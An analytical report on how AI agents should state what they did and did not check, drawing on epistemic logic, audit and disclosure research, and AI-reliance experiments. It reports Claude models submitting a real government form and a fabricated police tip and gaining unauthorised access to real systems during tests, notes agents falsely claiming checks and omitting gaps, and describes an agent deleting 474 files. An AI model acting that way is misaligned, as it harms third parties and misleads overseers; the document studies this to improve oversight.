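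The state depends on what the agent has come across, so an agent that searches less thoroughly for affected systems knows of fewer gaps to disclose. The delivery firm, for example, is in the third row only because the access list includes a login in its name. If the firm had used a shared login, the agent might never have thought of it, and the report would have been shorter and more reassuring.

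A reader usually can't tell whether an agent never considered something or considered it and left it out. Smyth and colleagues could count silent omissions in their file reviews because they gave each agent a fixed folder and knew every file in it. Nobody has a complete list of the people a database change might affect. Benchmarks like theirs therefore measure whether agents disclose gaps in a known set, but provide little evidence about effects outside it.

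A language model can also fail to consider a possibility it knows about. It has probably learned from its training text that marketing departments copy customer tables, but this didn't come up in this run. One question from the user might be enough to raise it.

### The logic of unawareness

Logicians and economists have worked out what someone can know about their own unawareness. Here, an agent is "aware" of a statement if it can consider that statement, which has nothing to do with consciousness.

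In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern distinguished two kinds of belief. An agent implicitly believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Explicit belief requires awareness of the statement as well. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* gives the same definition for knowledge, where K stands for implicit knowledge, A for awareness and X for explicit knowledge:

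Xφ = Kφ ∧ Aφ

Suppose the agent has read a database log showing that a shared login copies the whole customer table on the first of every month. The agent implicitly knows about the copying because it happens in every situation that fits the log. But if the agent never considers whether anyone copies the table, it doesn't explicitly know about the copying and can't report it.

In one common version of this logic, an agent is aware of a sentence only if it is aware of every basic statement in the sentence. An agent that is unaware of "marketing's copy still works" is also unaware of "marketing's copy no longer works" and of "I did not check whether marketing's copy works". So an agent told to list everything it didn't check can't produce the fourth row of the table. The agent does know what it is aware of, so it could in principle list everything in the first three rows. *A Representation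 of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) reaches a similar result with a stricter definition of explicit knowledge. Its agents explicitly know what they are aware of, but they have no explicit knowledge of their unawareness.

The older models that economists used can't represent unawareness at all, as Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998. A standard model has a single list of possible states of the world. An event is a set of those states, and the agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. The three economists proposed that unawareness should have these properties:

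- An agent that is unaware of an event doesn't know the event, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each property sounds reasonable, but together they imply that an agent in a standard model can't be unaware of anything. Suppose the agent is unaware of marketing's copy. By the third property, it is also unaware that it is unaware of the copy. By the first, it then doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the copy. But by the second, "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of the copy" is true in every state, and in a standard model the agent knows whatever is true in every state. So it does know that it doesn't know this, which is a contradiction.

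Dropping the rule that agents know whatever is true in every state doesn't help much. If agents still know the consequences of what they know, an agent that is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

The difficulty is that the model gives the agent a complete list of states from the start, and each state already specifies whether marketing has a copy. One solution is to use several lists with different levels of detail, so that an agent unaware of marketing's copy reasons with states that don't mention it. In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) compare this approach, developed by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, with Fagin and Halpern's. They consider Fagin and Halpern's model best suited to the perspective of an outsider modelling the agent. A user who knows about marketing's copy has that perspective on the report, but the agent that wrote it does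 not.

Halpern and Leandro Rêgo found a way for the agent itself to express the gap. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, they extend Fagin and Halpern's logic so that it can express "there is some statement x". An agent can then have this piece of explicit knowledge:

X(∃x ¬Ax)

In words, the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of, but the formula doesn't identify what. Similarly, a new employee can know that the company has procedures nobody has told her about without being able to name one. This is compatible with the second property above because that property concerns a particular event.

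An agent that has changed a database usually doesn't know whether its list of effects is complete. The first version of Halpern and Rêgo's logic could not represent that uncertainty, so in 2013 they revised it to allow an agent to be unsure whether it was aware of everything. In a report, the agent would write, "there may be effects I have not considered."

That sentence is true of almost every task, so it is a generic disclaimer unless the agent adds a specific reason to suspect that it missed something. Anthropic gave such a reason after discovering that contractors had been chatting with its models while its bioweapon filters were off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and said the discovery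 suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic couldn't name the other issues, but it had evidence that its way of listing risks could miss a whole area. The database agent could write something similar: "I learned of the delivery firm only from the name on a login, so other outside firms may use this table under shared logins."

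### Closed and open scope statements

A closed scope statement lists only what the agent examined, as in "I examined the support application and the nightly export, and nothing else." An open scope statement covers everything except the exceptions it names, as in "I examined everything except the delivery firm."

The closed statement means that the agent examined the application and the export and no other system. The open statement means that the agent examined everything that reads the table except the delivery firm. If it turns out that marketing's copy also reads the table, the closed statement is still true because it was only about what the agent did, but the open statement was already false before anyone found the copy.

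An open statement is safe if someone has already defined the full set. An agent that reviews a folder of 240 proofs can write "all except these 113", because anyone can count the files. The audit-style wording earlier works the same way, because it limits the claim to systems on the access list.

The drawback of a closed statement is that the reader has to supply the missing items. A database administrator who reads "the application and the export, and nothing else" may think of the delivery firm immediately, but a new manager may not. A customer waiting for a text has no way to know that the firm uses the table. An agent could also use a true closed statement to avoid mentioning a gap it knows about.

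A closed statement should therefore come with the known gaps and an account of the search:

> I examined only the support application and the nightly export. I know of one other reader, the delivery firm, whose systems I can't access. I looked for readers in the access list and the company's code. Neither would show a person who copies the table through a shared login.

The last sentence describes the kind of reader the search would miss. To write it, the agent needs to have thought of shared logins in general, but it doesn't need to know that marketing uses one. A manager who does know can now see that the search may have missed marketing.

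### The forms that Claude submitted

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", and did not name the organisations involved.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.

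In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a made-up tip saying the sender had seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page described no suspect. The police department's spam filter caught the tip, and it never reached investigators.

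These accounts establish what the models did, but not what they believed. Anthropic says the transcript suggests that Haiku 4.5 was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. We can only guess whether either model considered what would happen after it submitted the form.

A scope statement could have revealed the first mistake if it had to include the address of every form the model submitted. The address would have identified the government's real website even if the model had confused it with the practice copy, whereas "I submitted the practice form" would have hidden the mistake. Because the statement would have come after the submission, including the address could have led to an earlier correction but could not have prevented the mistake.

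A list of the actions the agent avoided would have revealed less about the police tip. As the law professor Anat Lior explains in PhillyVoice, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't forbid submitting forms. The model could have gone through the instructions one by one and truthfully reported that it had not logged in, created an account or bought anything, without ever mentioning the tip.

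A complete list of submitted forms, with the page and text of each, would have included the tip. Even if the list didn't mention that a detective could waste time on a false lead, most people would realise that as soon as they saw an invented witness statement submitted to a police website.

Someone would still have had to read the list. Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September while reviewing records of its tests. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

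Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its author didn't think of, while a list of permitted actions excludes it. Open and closed scope statements differ in a similar way. If Haiku 4.5 had followed a list that allowed only reading pages and clicking links, it would not have sent the tip. But such a strict list would also have blocked many harmless tasks, such as using a website's search box, which is usually a form too.

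Anthropic's search for such incidents was also incomplete. In an assessment of intrusions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic says it first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic later scanned that set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

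"We found three incidents in the transcripts we scanned" would still be true, whereas "We found every incident" would have been false from the start. Anthropic's October report also limits its claim to what was searched. In the passage PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it began with cybersecurity tests, widened the search to tests with deliberate internet access, and looked for serious incidents before less serious ones. It had found no further incidents of similar severity "to date". These details let readers ask what the search left out, which would be hard if Anthropic had reported only the number of incidents.

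### Eight accurate reports and one missing update

When several agents share a job, each can report its own part accurately and still leave a gap between the parts. The August 2026 blog post *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* gives an example, though one practitioner's anecdote can't show how common the problem is.

The practitioner had eight agents work in parallel, each converting a different repository (a project's collection of files) to the same format. All eight finished and accurately reported success, but none had updated the document that tracked the whole project. According to the post, each agent had assumed that the other seven might be editing the document, so it left the document alone.

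If that explanation is right, the agents knew about the document and chose not to update it. The gap then belonged in the second row of the table, and any of them could have written "I did not update the tracking document, because other agents may be editing it." The practitioner would have known to check the document from one such sentence, and eight would have made it obvious that nobody had updated it.

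The same thing could happen if no agent thought of the shared task. Eight closed statements of the form "I converted this repository and nothing else" would all be true, but together they would cover only the eight repositories. To notice the missing update, someone would need a list of the project's tasks that included updating the tracking document. The agent or person who divides up the work is best placed to keep that list, and can prevent the problem by assigning the update to a named agent.

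The post argues that an agent's summary "inherits the agent's blind spot", because the same process did the work and described it. The practitioner's response after another agent deleted 474 files shows how to check for omissions. He opened four of the files the agent said it had kept, which could only show whether those four were still there. He also counted the deletions in the version-control record, which lists every change to the files and so could have revealed a deletion the agent hadn't reported.

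### Finding what the agent missed

The most direct remedy is to give the agent an inventory of systems and affected people from another source. For the customer database, the accounts department could list the outside firms the company pays, and each department head could list the files their staff make from customer data. The agent would then have to mark every entry as checked, unchecked or unobservable. If the list included marketing's monthly copy, the agent would have to account for it even if it hadn't thought of it on its own.

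The inventory has to draw on information that the agent didn't have. An inventory that the agent compiles from the same access list will have the same gaps. The user could also withhold the inventory until the agent has written its own list of affected systems. If the agent missed three of ten entries, the user would have good reason to doubt its searches elsewhere.

An inventory can be out of date. The practitioner with the eight agents had also returned to a project after a month, and its notes listed fourteen repositories that still needed conversion. Some had since been emptied, and new ones were missing from the notes. A report that relies on an inventory should therefore state when the inventory was compiled and by whom.

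Some tasks have no useful inventory of affected parties. For example, someone who sends an agent to random web pages can't list in advance every organisation it might contact. A record of every form, message and file the agent sent would work better, because it can be complete without anyone predicting where the agent would go. A longer inventory gives an agent more items it could falsely claim to have checked, so a program should compare those claims with the logs.

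Another remedy is to let the people who may be affected ask questions. The delivery firm knows whether its software accepts a plus sign, and the person in marketing knows about the monthly copy. The agent can't ask people it doesn't know about, but the company can post a notice before the change: "If you use customers' phone numbers from this database in any way, tell us by Thursday." The notice can reach the person in marketing even though the agent doesn't know the copy exists. It won't reach the customers who depend on the delivery texts, so someone has to ask questions on their behalf.

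Affected parties may also have evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic's transcript could show that Haiku 4.5 had submitted the tip, but the Philadelphia police could see that their filter had marked it as spam and that it had never reached their Real-Time Crime Center. They could check this only once they knew about the tip. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that American officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties. This requirement helps only with incidents a company has already found.

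A second examiner can help if it has different information. If the first agent worked from the access list, the second could work from the log of database queries, which would show someone copying the whole table every month. Preparing material for an outsider can also expose a gap. While assembling records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic itself found the transcripts its first scan had missed.

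Two searches can even give a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then catching a second group and counting how many are already marked. In the same way, if the first search finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂ and m items appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose one agent finds three systems that read the table and another finds four, with two in common. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. Together they found five, so there may be one more that neither found.

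With such small numbers, the estimate is very rough. It also assumes that the two searches are independent and that every system is equally easy to find. If both agents read the same access list and find the same three systems, the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which suggests that nothing is missing, even if many people copy the table through a shared login.

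## Do readers of audits and other qualified reports act on the qualifications?

A disclosed gap protects people only if a reader does something about it. In the database example, the agent warns that customers may not get a text before a delivery. The manager who receives the report then has to take four steps, and any of them can fail:

| Step | What the manager has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
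| Noticing | Read the sentence about the delivery firm | She stops reading at "all passed" |
| Understanding | See that nobody has tested the firm's systems | She thinks the firm has lost its access to the database |
| Applying | Become less confident that the change is safe | She still considers the job finished |
| Acting | Call the firm before the first round of deliveries | She assumes that someone else will call |

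Suppose each of the four steps works 80% of the time when the previous one has worked. The manager then calls the firm in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of cases. A warning she couldn't miss would raise this only to 51%. These figures are invented, but they show why we can't infer much about the whole chain from evidence about one step. Most research on how people read audits, contracts and risk diagrams covers only one or two steps.

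### Noticing

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

The 2009 version of the study covered 45,091 households and 66 companies, using a month of browsing records that showed every page a person visited and the time spent there. The researchers used a generous threshold, counting a licence as opened if the person stayed on its page for at least one second. Shoppers ignored licences however accessible they were, so a more prominent link would probably have made little difference.

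The few shoppers who looked at licences were more likely to open those of small companies and of slightly suspicious products, such as free software. That is a sensible way to choose what to read, but it suggests that people who trust an agent may be the least likely to read its qualifications. The comparison is limited because browsing records can't show whether somebody read a licence that appeared during installation, and because a shopper usually has less at stake than a company that has just changed its live database.

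Some economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. If a seller offers all customers the same terms and can't afford to lose the careful readers, everyone gets good terms. Bakos and colleagues tested this by estimating what it would cost software companies to add one term that favours buyers, maintenance and support. Adding it would have cost the companies more than losing every customer who read the licence. An agent's user has even less protection from other readers, because each final report covers a single job and often nobody else has a reason to read it.

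Readers of audit reports are more often professionals, but they skip text too. Gray, Turner and colleagues held focus groups with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, non-professional investors and auditors for *Perceptions and misperceptions regarding the unqualified auditor's report by financial statement preparers* (2011). They found that users of financial statements valued the audit but did not read the entire report. One respondent to a survey by CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, described what mattered in an audit report as "Clean vs. not clean. Otherwise, not important, since it is boilerplate" (*Independent Auditor's Report Survey Results*, 2010).

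Such readers can still notice a qualification, because auditors use standard wording for a clean opinion and an experienced reader can spot a departure from it in seconds. CFA Institute (2011) wanted to keep this pass/fail element for that reason, while adding more detail for investors who want it.

Placement may also matter. Chong and Pflugrath ran an experiment in which they moved the opinion to the front of the audit report. This appeared to bring readers' expectations of an audit somewhat closer to what auditors do, according to *Comment letter prepared in response to the IIASB Invitation to comment* (Bédard, Coram and colleagues, 2012), a summary for the IAASB of research on audit reports. Bédard, Coram and colleagues had found no other study of the order of information.

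### Understanding

Auditors have tried for decades to correct readers' mistaken ideas about audits by adding explanations. In the late 1980s, American auditors adopted a longer standard report that described their responsibilities and those of the company's managers. Researchers then tested how people, including bank loan officers, understood it.

According to Bédard and colleagues, investors noticed the new wording and came to believe that auditors had less responsibility than before. But the longer report didn't change investors' view of how likely an auditor was to detect fraud, and in some areas it widened the gap between what readers expected of an audit and what auditors did. A later international standard expanded the explanations again, with even less success.

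*Financial Statement Users' Perceptions of the IAASB's ISA 700 Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2009), a study in Germany and the Netherlands, similarly found that under that later standard, detailed explanations of responsibilities and of the audit's task and scope did not narrow the gap and were partly detrimental. This suggests that a paragraph on scope may not make readers interpret a report correctly. However, these were standard explanations of audits in general, whereas a sentence naming the delivery firm gives the reader a fact about one particular job.

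In the focus groups, Gray and colleagues also found that users, company finance staff and even auditors were unclear about how much assurance an ordinary audit report provides. This casts doubt on the distinction between reasonable and limited assurance, since a reader who doesn't know how much a full audit establishes can't judge what "substantially lower" assurance means.

Focus groups can't measure how much that confusion affects decisions. Researchers would have to give two groups of lenders the same accounts, one with a full audit report and the other with a limited-assurance report, and compare the loans they approve. If both groups lent on the same terms, the difference in wording would have had no practical effect.

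Bédard and colleagues draw on studies with more than 1,400 participants, which consistently suggest that users would value knowing more about how the auditor carried out the audit. But the studies asked about disclosures that didn't yet exist, so they couldn't show whether people would read them. Users don't finish the current report, which is a reason to doubt that they would.

### Missing branches

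A reader who knows that a list of risks is incomplete should allow for the missing ones. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people do this in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, and theirs showed why a car might fail to start.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which people estimated how many of every 100 car starting failures belonged to each category in a fault tree. One group of 93 people saw six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category labelled "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups of students saw trees that lacked three of the six branches.

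People who saw the full tree attributed about 8 failures in 100 to "All Other Problems" and 39 to starting, ignition and mischief. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 to "All Other Problems", but they attributed 14. The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and compared those who saw the shorter tree with those who saw the full one.

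| Participants | Missing branches | Expected under "All Other Problems" | Actual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group of students, for example, the estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. This happened even though the instructions said that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and the diagram included a place to put the rest. A general notice that the list was incomplete was not enough to prevent the error, and a general notice in an agent's report, such as "Some external systems may need attention", would probably do little better.

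Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "All Other Problems", while the students who lacked the same branches moved only 16%. But the difference could be chance, because this group had only 16 mechanics and the comparison group had 13. Even if the difference is real, the experienced mechanics still accounted for less than half of what was missing.

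The expected figures come from other people's estimates, not from records of why cars fail to start. This doesn't weaken the main result that people's estimates depended heavily on which branches they saw. A second study replicated this result and found that people who saw an incomplete tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. In the database example, a manager might likewise think the whole change is safer because the report doesn't mention the delivery firm.

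Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to test three explanations for the underestimate. The availability explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the diagram brings only some to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that the categories have unclear boundaries, so a person might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes.

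These explanations suggest different remedies for an agent's report. If availability is responsible, naming the delivery firm should help because it brings the firm to mind. If the categories are ambiguous, the report has to make clear that "the tests passed" covers only the support application. If the manager trusts the agent to have listed everything important, explaining how the agent searched and what it could have missed may help.

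Naming a risk can also make people overrate it. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely whatever the evidence. They cite scientists who soon regretted raising the remote danger that laboratories might release newly created organisms. A manager who reads three sentences about the delivery firm might worry too much about the firm and too little about the finance team's spreadsheets.

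### Drawing conclusions from silence

A list can be short because its author chose to leave something out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work implying that buyers should assume the worst about any information a seller could reveal but withholds.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the number and can either prove it at no cost or keep quiet, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by revealing it, so buyers would expect the remaining quiet sellers to have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. Sellers with a 3 would then reveal it too, and the average among quiet sellers would fall to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 would follow, leaving only those with a 1, who would gain nothing by revealing it.

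By the same reasoning, an agent that had opened the finance team's spreadsheets and found that they worked would presumably have said so. If the report doesn't mention them, the manager should assume the agent didn't check them.

People in experiments don't fully follow this reasoning. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which a sender had private information and a receiver had to act with or without it. Senders could withhold the information, but anything they did report was verifiable, according to the researchers' earlier account of the experiments. The instructions told participants that their cash payment depended partly on their own and other people's decisions, so mistakes cost them money.

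Senders revealed favourable information, withheld unfavourable information, and disclosed less often than the theory predicts. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the choices of those who withheld more were consistent with these beliefs.

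If buyers assume that an undisclosed quality is 2.5 on the five-level scale, sellers with a 1 or 2 gain by withholding it, while sellers with a 3 or more still disclose it. The undisclosed products actually average 1.5, so buyers overestimate them by one point on average. If users rate agents' reports with the same bias, training on those ratings could also reward agents for not mentioning gaps in their checks.

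The game was easier for the reader than an agent's report in two ways. The sender could withhold information but not lie about it, whereas agents often falsely claim to have checked something. The receiver also knew that the sender had something to disclose. A manager whose report doesn't mention the spreadsheets can't be sure the agent has anything to disclose about them, because it may have checked them and found nothing worth mentioning.

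Repeated feedback may be harder to get as well. A manager who uses the same agent every day might learn that it often doesn't mention gaps in its checks, but only if she finds out about those gaps. If the delivery firm's software happens to accept the new phone numbers, she learns nothing about how the agent reports, and next time she may be a little more willing to assume there are no gaps when the agent mentions none.

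### Acting

Changes in share prices provide the best evidence that people act on an auditor's warning. Many of these studies concern going-concern warnings, which auditors give when they have serious doubts that a company can stay in business. Bédard and colleagues describe mixed results:

- Citron, Taffler and Uang found significant price falls around the announcement of such warnings at non-financial companies.
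- Taffler, Lu and Kausar found that the British market reacted too little.
- Herbohn, Ragunathan and Garsden found no short-term reaction when companies released annual reports that contained a warning.
- Ogneva and Subramanyam followed shares for 12 months after a company's first warning. They found no significant abnormal losses in Australia, and the American result depended on how they calculated the return that investors should have expected.

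In the largest of the studies, Menon and Williams examined 1,194 companies between 1995 and 2006. Returns were worse than expected when the warning became public, and the reaction was stronger if the auditor mentioned trouble obtaining finance. This suggests investors respond to the specific news in a warning as well as to its presence.

A few professional traders can move a share price even if most shareholders never open the report, so a price change doesn't show how many people read it. The price may also stay stable when investors do read the report, because they may already have known about the trouble. Bédard and colleagues conclude that this kind of paragraph gives users little information once the company has disclosed the problem elsewhere, such as in the notes to its accounts.

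Going-concern warnings also differ from scope limitations because the auditor has found a reason for concern, rather than merely lacking evidence. In the database example, a going-concern warning is closer to "the monthly call report now fails" than to "I could not check the delivery firm". Investors might react much less to scope limitations, but none of these price studies tested that.

Bédard and colleagues cite work by Schneider and Church on loan decisions as part of the evidence that auditors' opinions on internal controls are useful. They also describe a consultants' study from France, where auditors have to justify their assessments. Users there appreciated the auditor flagging important areas and looked more closely at those items, but they did not find a mere description of the audit procedures very useful.

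The French result favours reports that direct the reader's attention. Someone who wants to check the agent's work may need a long account of 212 tests, but a manager is more likely to act on "ask the delivery firm to test one record before tomorrow". The summary dates from 2012, though, when the IAASB was still considering whether to require auditors to highlight important matters, and auditors' reports have grown longer since then.

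A qualification can also affect people who never read it. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of consumers whom a seller had deceived. Clauses that the consumers had ignored when they signed still had a significant, harmful psychological effect once they discovered the deception. An agent's unread qualification might likewise fail to prevent a missed delivery, yet leave the manager blaming herself because the report had mentioned the firm.

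### Rare warnings and routine text

Investors sometimes respond to an auditor's warning, while software shoppers ignore almost every licence. One likely reason is that modified audit opinions are rare, so they stand out. A respondent to the CFA Institute's 2011 survey wrote that opinions are "almost invariably unqualified".

Readers have a good reason to pay more attention to rare warnings. Suppose 5% of an agent's jobs cause harm, and its reports include a warning for 80% of the harmful jobs and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 jobs, 40 harmful ones and 19 harmless ones have the warning, so a job with the warning has a 68% chance of causing harm. If every report includes the warning, the chance stays at 5%, and a reader who skips it loses no information.

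This calculation assumes that the agent gives the warning mostly when something is wrong. A warning added to 2% of reports at random would be just as rare but useless. An agent that often doesn't know which jobs are harmful would also find it much harder to reserve warnings for them.

Standard wording and familiar consequences probably also help readers act on qualifications. An investor knows how a clean opinion normally reads and what may follow a going-concern warning, such as trouble with lenders. A software shopper who opens a licence has to work out which of its many clauses are unusual and whether any will ever matter. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reading and understanding the terms, because opening them takes almost no effort.

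But the studies don't isolate any of these causes. Investors and software shoppers differ in their training, in how much money they have at stake and in how quickly they can act. A trader can sell a share within seconds, while a shopper who dislikes a clause usually can't negotiate a better one. To test the effect of rarity alone, researchers would have to give similar readers the same warning and vary only how often it had appeared in earlier reports.

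Menon and Williams found that investors reacted more strongly to going-concern warnings when the auditor mentioned a financing problem. Rarity can't explain this difference either, because all the warnings were of the same type. New and specific information seems to matter, although companies that can't raise money may simply be in worse trouble.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes keeping contract warnings rare, to save consumers' limited attention for the terms most likely to surprise them. Sellers would have to use a box with a standard border for unfavourable terms that customers don't expect. They couldn't put ordinary terms in the box, and they would have to list the terms outside it in order of importance to consumers.

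Agents face a harder version of this problem, because nearly every job leaves something unchecked. If an agent gives every gap the same prominence, readers may come to treat its qualifications as routine, like the terms of a software licence. If it mentions only the serious gaps, readers may take its silence about the others as reassurance, as many receivers did in the disclosure game. An agent could partly avoid both problems by listing every known gap but putting first those that should change what the reader does next, such as the one about the delivery firm.

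## Do users of AI systems act on stated limits?

Users of AI systems are much more likely to act on a stated limit if it points to something they can check than if it is a general warning. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with chatbots, in which people see an AI's answer to a question and decide whether to adopt it. They may accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). Researchers need to measure both, because a warning that made everybody reject every answer would end over-reliance but make the AI useless.

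### General warnings

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

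One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer, which reminded them to verify it and warned that the chatbot might "not have complete information about your context". For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least sure of. The fourth group saw only the reasoning and had to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on a logic question after first choosing a different one.

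| Version of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning only | 58% | 37% |

With the disclaimer, people followed less of the wrong advice but still followed the right advice at least as much. Highlighting mostly made people use the AI less. It cut the use of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and the use of right advice by 14, although the second drop could be due to chance.

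The disclaimer's success could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues divided the first column by the second to get a ratio, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). But they tested three changes on two tasks. Even if none of the changes had any effect, six independent comparisons would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars, and even on the logic questions the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times, while someone who uses an agent for work might see it that often in a morning. The researchers acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning.

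*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire by making people more confident in an AI, but the evidence is thin. The 52 participants rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI, and some wrote afterwards that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits. Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted paragraphs with a disclaimer more than those without one. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the average was 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold and 3.12 for paragraphs that had no disclaimer. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the ratings probably measured something else.

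*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments of this kind and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one, by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's advice on diagnoses. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but this did not significantly reduce the influence of an AI's false claims. The notice on the incomplete fault trees was similarly vague.

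### Sources and explanations

A specific cue can also make matters worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI's answer either alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
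|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why wrong answers convinced more people than right ones when given without explanations or sources. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, but most of the benefit for wrong answers disappeared when an explanation was also given.

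This is a problem for scope-qualified reports because they contain a lot of explanation. When the AI gave a correct answer without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. A manager who receives a long report on 212 tests and two software versions might likewise take the detail as a sign of care and ask nothing about the delivery firm.

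Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for all of the difference.

Contradictions helped people notice errors. Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself, for example by saying yes to the Brazil question and then giving population figures that implied no. Only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

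Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source text with explanations more directly. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught |
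|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | about 41% |

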